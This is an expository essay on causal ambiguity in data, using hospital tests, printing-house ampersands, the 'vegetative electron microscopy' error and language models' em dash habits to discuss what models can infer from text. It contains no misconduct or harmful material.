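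Two imperfect tests can also be enough if patients either have sepsis or don't. The four combinations of results give three independent frequencies at each hospital, or six in all, which matches the number of unknowns: the share of patients with sepsis at each hospital and the two error rates of each test. The method uses the same difference between the hospitals' patients that created the ambiguity, so sepsis must be more common at one hospital than at the other. Each test must also be informative and equally accurate at both hospitals, and the tests' errors must be unrelated to each other and to survival.

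Even an estimate of the flag's error rate would help limit how much of the gap between the hospitals could be due to differences in their patients. If the flag is wrong equally often in both directions and at both hospitals, that limit is 7.5 points when the error rate is 5% and 16 points when it is 10%. Patient differences can explain the full 9.6 points only if the error rate is at least about 6.3%.

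For the printing houses, a historian could measure the columns in the surviving books and compare how often each house used ampersands at the same width. This would settle whether the compositors' habits differed, but only if width were the only hidden cause. If taste also mattered, lines of the same width could still come from different mixes of writers. If the books were lost, two old catalogues describing their columns might be enough, provided each catalogue was equally reliable for both houses and the two catalogues' mistakes were unrelated.

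The historian would also have to avoid measuring only the books that looked interesting. Hospital records have this problem because a laboratory result exists only if a clinician ordered the test, often because they suspected the condition it detects. Shahin and colleagues prove that when the decision to test can depend on the quantity being tested, the records can't be used to determine how that quantity is distributed among untested patients. Similarly, if bibliographers had recorded column widths mainly for heavily abbreviated books, the historian could not use their notes to determine how wide the columns were in the rest.

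## What language models learn from ambiguous patterns

Most language models train on text without column widths or compositors' names attached. Suppose two learners study the ampersand corpus without that information. One learns the process-constraint model, in which narrow columns caused the ampersands, and the other learns the author-intention model, in which the writers' taste did. Both models give every line the same probability, so they have the same prediction error, an average surprisal of 1.72 bits per line.

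Then a printer with a wide page asks whether to use an ampersand or "and". The first learner recommends "and", because a wide page has room for it. The second bases its recommendation on the writer's taste, so it recommends ampersands to anyone who prefers compact text, however wide the page is.

### The cost of the wrong model

With the fair-coin numbers, resetting the corpus in wide columns cuts the share of ampersands to 11.3% if column width was the cause and leaves it at 50% if taste was. The table gives the cost of each forecast, in extra bits per line compared with a forecast of the true share:

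| Forecast share of ampersands | Cost if column width was the cause | Cost if taste was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3% (process constraint) | 0 | 0.66 |
| 50% (author intention) | 0.49 | 0 |
| 30.7% (even odds on the two models) | 0.15 | 0.12 |

A developer who tested the learners only on lines from the old corpus would never see these losses. Hedging between the models greatly reduces the worst-case loss, but a printer still has to choose one word to set.

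A small sample of text from the new pages would be enough to reveal a wrong forecast. If ten lines, each from a different job, contain one ampersand in total, they favour the process-constraint model by about 39 to 1. This test requires that the learner knows the pages are wide and that the printer hasn't followed the learner's advice. If the printer had followed it, the pages would show what the learner recommended, regardless of what the writers wanted.

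In practice, a language model's answer about wide pages might not depend on the ampersand pattern. Its training text probably includes histories of printing, some of which explain that compositors abbreviated to fill their lines. This testimony about how people produced the text is useful if such histories are mostly accurate. The ambiguity matters more for patterns that nobody has explained in writing, or that people have explained wrongly.

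### Prompting and intervening

A user could type "This page has wide columns" and ask a language model to write the next line. The model calculates what is likely to come next given the words so far, based on texts in which similar words appeared. The prompt is an observation rather than an intervention, even though it resembles resetting the page, because the original writers and compositors finished their work long ago.

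The probability a network gives after a column-width label can differ greatly from what would happen if someone changed the width. Suppose every transcription states the column width, and taste is the real cause of the ampersands. Writers with a compact taste always order narrow columns, and the rest always order wide ones. Only 11.3% of the lines labelled "wide" then have an ampersand, so a perfectly trained network gives a probability of 11.3% after that label. But if a printer put everyone's work in wide columns, the share of all lines with an ampersand would stay at 50%. If column width were the cause instead, the network would still give 11.3%, and putting everyone's work in wide columns would make the share 11.3% too. Prompting the network with the label therefore can't reveal which causal model is right.

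Changing a prompt is an intervention on the network, so it shows how the network's output depends on its input, but not how the writers would have responded to a different page.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a related problem for systems that act on their own predictions. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A learner sees which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not how the expert knew. In the learner's records, the opened box always contains the prize.

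Now the learner has to choose a box. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. The correct probability is

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. They propose treating the system's own outputs as interventions and learning only from what comes from outside. But working out an intervention's effect requires knowing the causal graph. If someone always put the prize in whichever box the expert chose, the records would look the same, and the learner would be right to be certain that the prize was in the box it chose.

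The mistake can also happen with ampersands. Suppose column width causes the ampersands, all lines on a page have the same width, and a network has to complete a real page without being given that width. By chance, it puts an ampersand in the first line. If a compositor had put it there, the probability that the column is narrow would be 0.887, and the probability of an ampersand in the next line would be 0.8. But the network's choice doesn't change the column's width, so the probability that a compositor would put an ampersand in the next line is still 0.5. If the network only has to generate a realistic page, 0.8 is correct, because real pages with one ampersand tend to have more.

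*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) concludes that a model that can predict a capable expert usually doesn't perform as well as the expert when it acts on those predictions. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) describes a learner that updates its beliefs only on how the world responds to its actions. The paper proves that this learner makes only finitely many large errors in imitating any computable behaviour, provided that the world sometimes reveals what the right action would have been. A fixed corpus doesn't provide this feedback. Similarly, a system that could have a page reset and see what the compositor did would get evidence that is missing from the text alone.

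### What the speaker meant

Even with the right causal model, a reader may be unable to tell what a particular writer meant. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a limit on how often anyone can recover a speaker's meaning from an utterance alone. In their model, M is the intended meaning, U is the utterance, and C is the context, which includes everything else that speaker and listener share, such as the earlier conversation. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance is the conditional entropy H(M | U), measured in bits. It has two parts:

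H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is irreducible ambiguity, which remains even for a listener who knows the context. The second is the uncertainty that only the context can resolve. If there are k possible meanings, with k greater than 2, the probability p of recovering the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(k − 1)

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Since p is on both sides, the ceiling has to be found numerically. It applies to any system that sees only the utterance, no matter how much text the system has trained on.

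Cheng and Cotterell first tested the formula on artificial languages with ten meanings. In one of these, 60% of utterances have a fixed meaning, and the rest can mean any of the ten, depending on the context. A listener who knows the context always understands. Without the context, H(M | U) is 0.4 × log₂ 10 = 1.33 bits, which gives a ceiling of 80.5%. But the ceiling can be well above what anyone could achieve. Here, the best possible listener would be right only 64% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), since guessing the meaning of an ambiguous utterance works once in ten tries.

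The next experiment used about 905,000 lines of Mandarin television subtitles, each with one pronoun that the speaker either said or left out. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?". Speakers dropped the pronoun in 20.3% of the lines. Using the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessing "I" gave the right answer 85% of the time. Classifiers that used the internal states of six models were barely better, and all were below the calculated ceiling of about 94%.

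That ceiling seems to treat each line as one of 13 forms, the twelve pronouns or a gap. The other words in a line can also help, so a better reader might in principle exceed 94%. The models' small gain over the simple rule is more informative, because they had access to the whole line. But the largest had 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that stronger models might do better.

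The second test used a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured chips and a listener tries to pick it out. The listener only has to match a description such as "darkish red" to one of the three chips, while someone who sees only the words has to guess the exact colour. The researchers counted a guess as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true colour, with each of three colour dimensions scaled from 0 to 1. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and no model reached it.

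This figure is better taken as an estimate than as a strict upper limit. In their proof, the researchers divided the colours into bins and assumed that a close guess always lands in the right bin. But if two bins are centred on 0.2 and 0.6, they meet at 0.4, so a guess of 0.41 for a true value of 0.39 is very close but falls in the wrong bin. The researchers also estimated the remaining uncertainty with a trained classifier, and a better classifier could raise the figure.

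What a speaker meant is a separate question from whether a convention or a constraint produced a pattern. An ampersand means "and" whether the writer liked it or had no room for the word. We might also know that a form's small boxes forced a clerk to write the date in numbers, and still not know whether "4/5" is in April or May. Cheng and Cotterell assume a known causal structure, in which context influences meaning and both influence the utterance, and ask how well a listener can recover one hidden value. The dispute over the ampersands is about the causal structure itself and what its hidden variable represents.

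### Reading intent, or knowing typical writers

A learner can often be right about a hidden cause without any help from the text. Suppose ten out of every eleven corpora like the ampersand corpus come from presses with narrow columns, and the other comes from writers who prefer compact text. A learner that always answers "narrow columns" is right 91% of the time, even though the two kinds of corpus look identical. So when a language model is good at recognising intentions, it may have identified them from the text, or it may have good priors about what writers typically want.

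*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studies messages in which people share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. Kwon trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal state as input, to tell the two kinds of message apart. In the first test, the sender states the wish in one clause and then ends with the same words in both versions, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse." On phrasings not seen in training, the probe at its best layer was right every time, while a classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time.

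In a harder test, the sender only implies the wish. A birthday present for the sender's mother suggests a wish for appreciation, and something for a portfolio suggests a wish for criticism. Across six models, the probes were right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for word counts. Probes for stated intent also worked on two models before instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, so those models had apparently learned the distinction from ordinary text. Liu and colleagues' theorem implies that a network's state is roughly a linear function of what the context reveals, in which case linear probes should find such concepts.

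This is good evidence that the networks distinguish the two kinds of message, but weaker evidence that they can identify what a real sender wants. The messages had no real senders, and Kwon assigned the intentions according to what such messages usually imply. Some people who mention a portfolio want praise. If 10% do, and they write the same words as the 90% who want criticism, no probe can classify both groups correctly. A probe that always predicts "criticism" would be 90% accurate but wrong about everyone who wants praise.

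The test also offered only two answers, both of them intentions. Suppose a website makes people say what their work is for before they can post it. The word "portfolio" would then appear in the message because of a production constraint, and the sender might have no particular wish for criticism. The test didn't cover this possibility.

Kwon also changed the networks' internal states. When a message called for recognition, one model by default replied without unwanted feedback 65% of the time. Pushing its internal state in a direction closely related to the probe's raised this to 98%. This shows that the direction affects the model's replies, but the experiment, like a change of prompt, intervened on the network and did not change any sender's intention.

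Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used texts by real authors whose purposes were on record. They asked 55 participants to think of a question, write a short text answering it, and then make up two other questions that the text might have been written to answer. The participants wrote 335 texts. The best model they tested, Gemini Pro 2.5, scored 0.76 at picking out the original question of the three, and human readers scored 0.60. Random choice would score about 0.33, and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.35.

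The texts contain information about the questions behind them. The original questions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.66 to their texts, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for the two sets of decoys. But Creanga and Dinu found no correlation between similarity and the models' choices, so the models were not simply picking the closest match.

The models may have relied partly on knowledge of how people write questions. In the published example, the original question is "Why do people get upset?", while the decoys are narrower questions about staying calm and about misunderstandings that escalate. If people tend to start with a broad question and make up narrower ones afterwards, a model could do well by choosing the broadest. Showing it the three questions without the text would test this, since any success would have to come from priors.

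Using priors is reasonable, as long as the learner doesn't mistake them for evidence about the individual. One of the Gemini models always reported over 80% confidence when it had to write the question itself, and its confidence correlated only weakly (0.25) with how close it came. A learner who knows only that 76% of such guesses are right should be 76% confident.

Neither study tests whether a model can distinguish an intention from a constraint. Every text in the second study answered a question, so the models only had to infer which question. A comparable test for constraints would use texts that look the same but have different recorded causes, such as terse telegrams from senders who wanted to save money and from senders who liked the style.

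### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory technique. No technique called "vegetative electron microscopy" exists, but by April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar. A reader who had only those papers could easily take it for a technical term that scientists use because other scientists do.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" may have come from either of two production errors. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested the first. According to Retraction Watch, a site that reports on problems in scientific publishing, he noticed a two-column article from 1959 with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the columns would have joined them. The second possible error is a mistranslation from Persian,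 in which the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Many of the papers that use the phrase have Iranian authors.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, tested whether language models would produce the phrase when asked to continue snippets of two digitised papers from the 1950s. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase. The older GPT-2 and BERT did not, but the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did.

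The researchers compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 had most likely picked up the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that they could do this only because OpenAI had disclosed that it used Common Crawl for GPT-3.

Since the prompts came from the old papers, GPT-3's outputs are fairly good evidence that its training text included the faulty scans. But GPT-3 might instead have learned the phrase from two Iranian papers published in 2017 and 2019, and produced it after any passage about bacteria and microscopes. Searching the training data could show whether it included the scans, the Iranian papers, or both. Snoswell and colleagues point out that few researchers outside large technology companies have the computers to work with a dataset that large.

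The test can't show how the phrase got into those two papers, but the dates rule out GPT-3. Snoswell and colleagues attribute the phrase in these papers to the translation slip. Any surviving Persian versions could confirm this if they have the word for "scanning" where the English has "vegetative". Papers from the 2020s are harder to explain, because their authors could have made the same slip, copied an earlier paper or used a language model. Each of the two accidents may therefore explain some of the papers.

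One journal editor explained the phrase differently. When Retraction Watch asked about a 2024 Elsevier paper, the publisher replied that the editor-in-chief had accepted the phrase as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The editor assumed that the authors had meant to write it. This reading makes grammatical sense but fits the paper badly, because the sample was cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

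The explanation affects the advice a language model should give. If the phrase is an established term, the model might reasonably suggest it to a chemist who asks how to examine a sample. If it is a scanning or translation error, the model should suggest scanning electron microscopy, even though its training text contains the other phrase. The error could also become a convention in Millikan's sense if enough authors repeated it because they had seen it in published work.

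### Em dashes

Many readers take frequent em dashes as a sign that a language model wrote the text. Goedecke reports in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that GPT-4o used about ten times as many as GPT-3.5. Proposed explanations for the models' use of em dashes include a convention, a production constraint and a filter.

Goedecke favours an explanation based on old books. Dashes were most common in English around 1860, at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades. AI companies began scanning printed books to get more training text, and if many of these were old, the models may have learned a nineteenth-century convention. Goedecke admits that this is largely speculation, and wonders why the models don't otherwise write like *Moby-Dick*.

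Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, traces the em dashes in models' prose to Markdown, a way of formatting web text with ordinary characters, such as "#" for a heading and a hyphen for a list item. Much of their training text is in Markdown, where various dashes separate units of text. Freeburg argues that models learn to mark boundaries with dashes because the format requires them, then carry the habit over into prose, where only the em dash looks normal.

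The filter is the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the company adjusts the model towards the answers the raters prefer. If raters like em dashes, the model will produce more of them, whatever made them available to the model.

Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies for essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid Markdown. Four of the models also took part in a second experiment, which added an instruction not to use em dashes:

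| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no restriction | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| no Markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| no Markdown or em dashes | 0 | 0 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

The instruction to avoid Markdown removed all the headings, lists and bold text from these four models' essays. Two Llama models from Meta used no em dashes under any instructions. Eight essays by human writers averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, with a range of 0.33 to 17.12.

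Em dashes can't just be a side effect of visible formatting, because GPT-4.1 kept most of them when the formatting was gone. Learning to predict the next word also doesn't always lead a model to overuse them, since the Llama models use none.

Old books alone can't explain the numbers either. A model that matched the 1860 average would use about 3.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, less than a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Even *Moby-Dick* has only about eight. Models could still have learned the habit from old books and had it strengthened by later training.

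However, the experiment can't show whether models learned em dashes from old books or Markdown, because it changed only their instructions, not their training text. Freeburg sees the surviving dashes as support for the Markdown account, since an instruction to avoid formatting shouldn't remove a normal punctuation mark, but the same would be true if models had learned the dashes from old books. The 98% fall in Claude Opus 4.6's em dash use may be better evidence of a link with Markdown, because avoiding headings and lists shouldn't affect a habit learned from novels. But the instruction also called for flowing prose, which could have reduced em dash use by itself.

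Freeburg also compared a Llama model before and after the later stages of training. The earlier version used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the later one used none in 9,241. Freeburg takes the four as a sign of a tendency learned from Markdown. But human writing of that length would contain about 26 on average, so this result is no evidence that Markdown had made em dashes more common. If both versions used them at the same underlying rate, chance would still put all four in the earlier version's essays about 5% of the time.

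The Markdown account is also hard to refute. If a model uses many em dashes, later training strengthened the habit, and if it uses few, later training suppressed it. Freeburg acknowledges this, and suggests looking at models trained on very little Markdown. Researchers have already trained models from scratch to study source labels, and they could do the same here with different training text:

| Main cause | Remove Markdown | Remove old books | Skip training on ratings |
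|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | fewer em dashes | no change | some em dashes remain |
| old books | no change | fewer em dashes | some em dashes remain |
| raters' preferences | no change | no change | fewer em dashes |

They would also have to remove text written by earlier language models. Otherwise the new models could learn the habit from that text, and removing the old books or the Markdown might make no difference even if one of those sources had started the habit.

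Some evidence about the raters already exists outside the text. Goedecke checked whether English-speaking raters in Africa might have passed on a local habit. That seems unlikely, because Goedecke found only about 0.2 em dashes per 1,000 words in a collection of Nigerian English. But Goedecke also mentions an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had added more em dashes because people liked them. That is the most direct evidence about OpenAI's models, though it doesn't explain why other companies' models use em dashes too.
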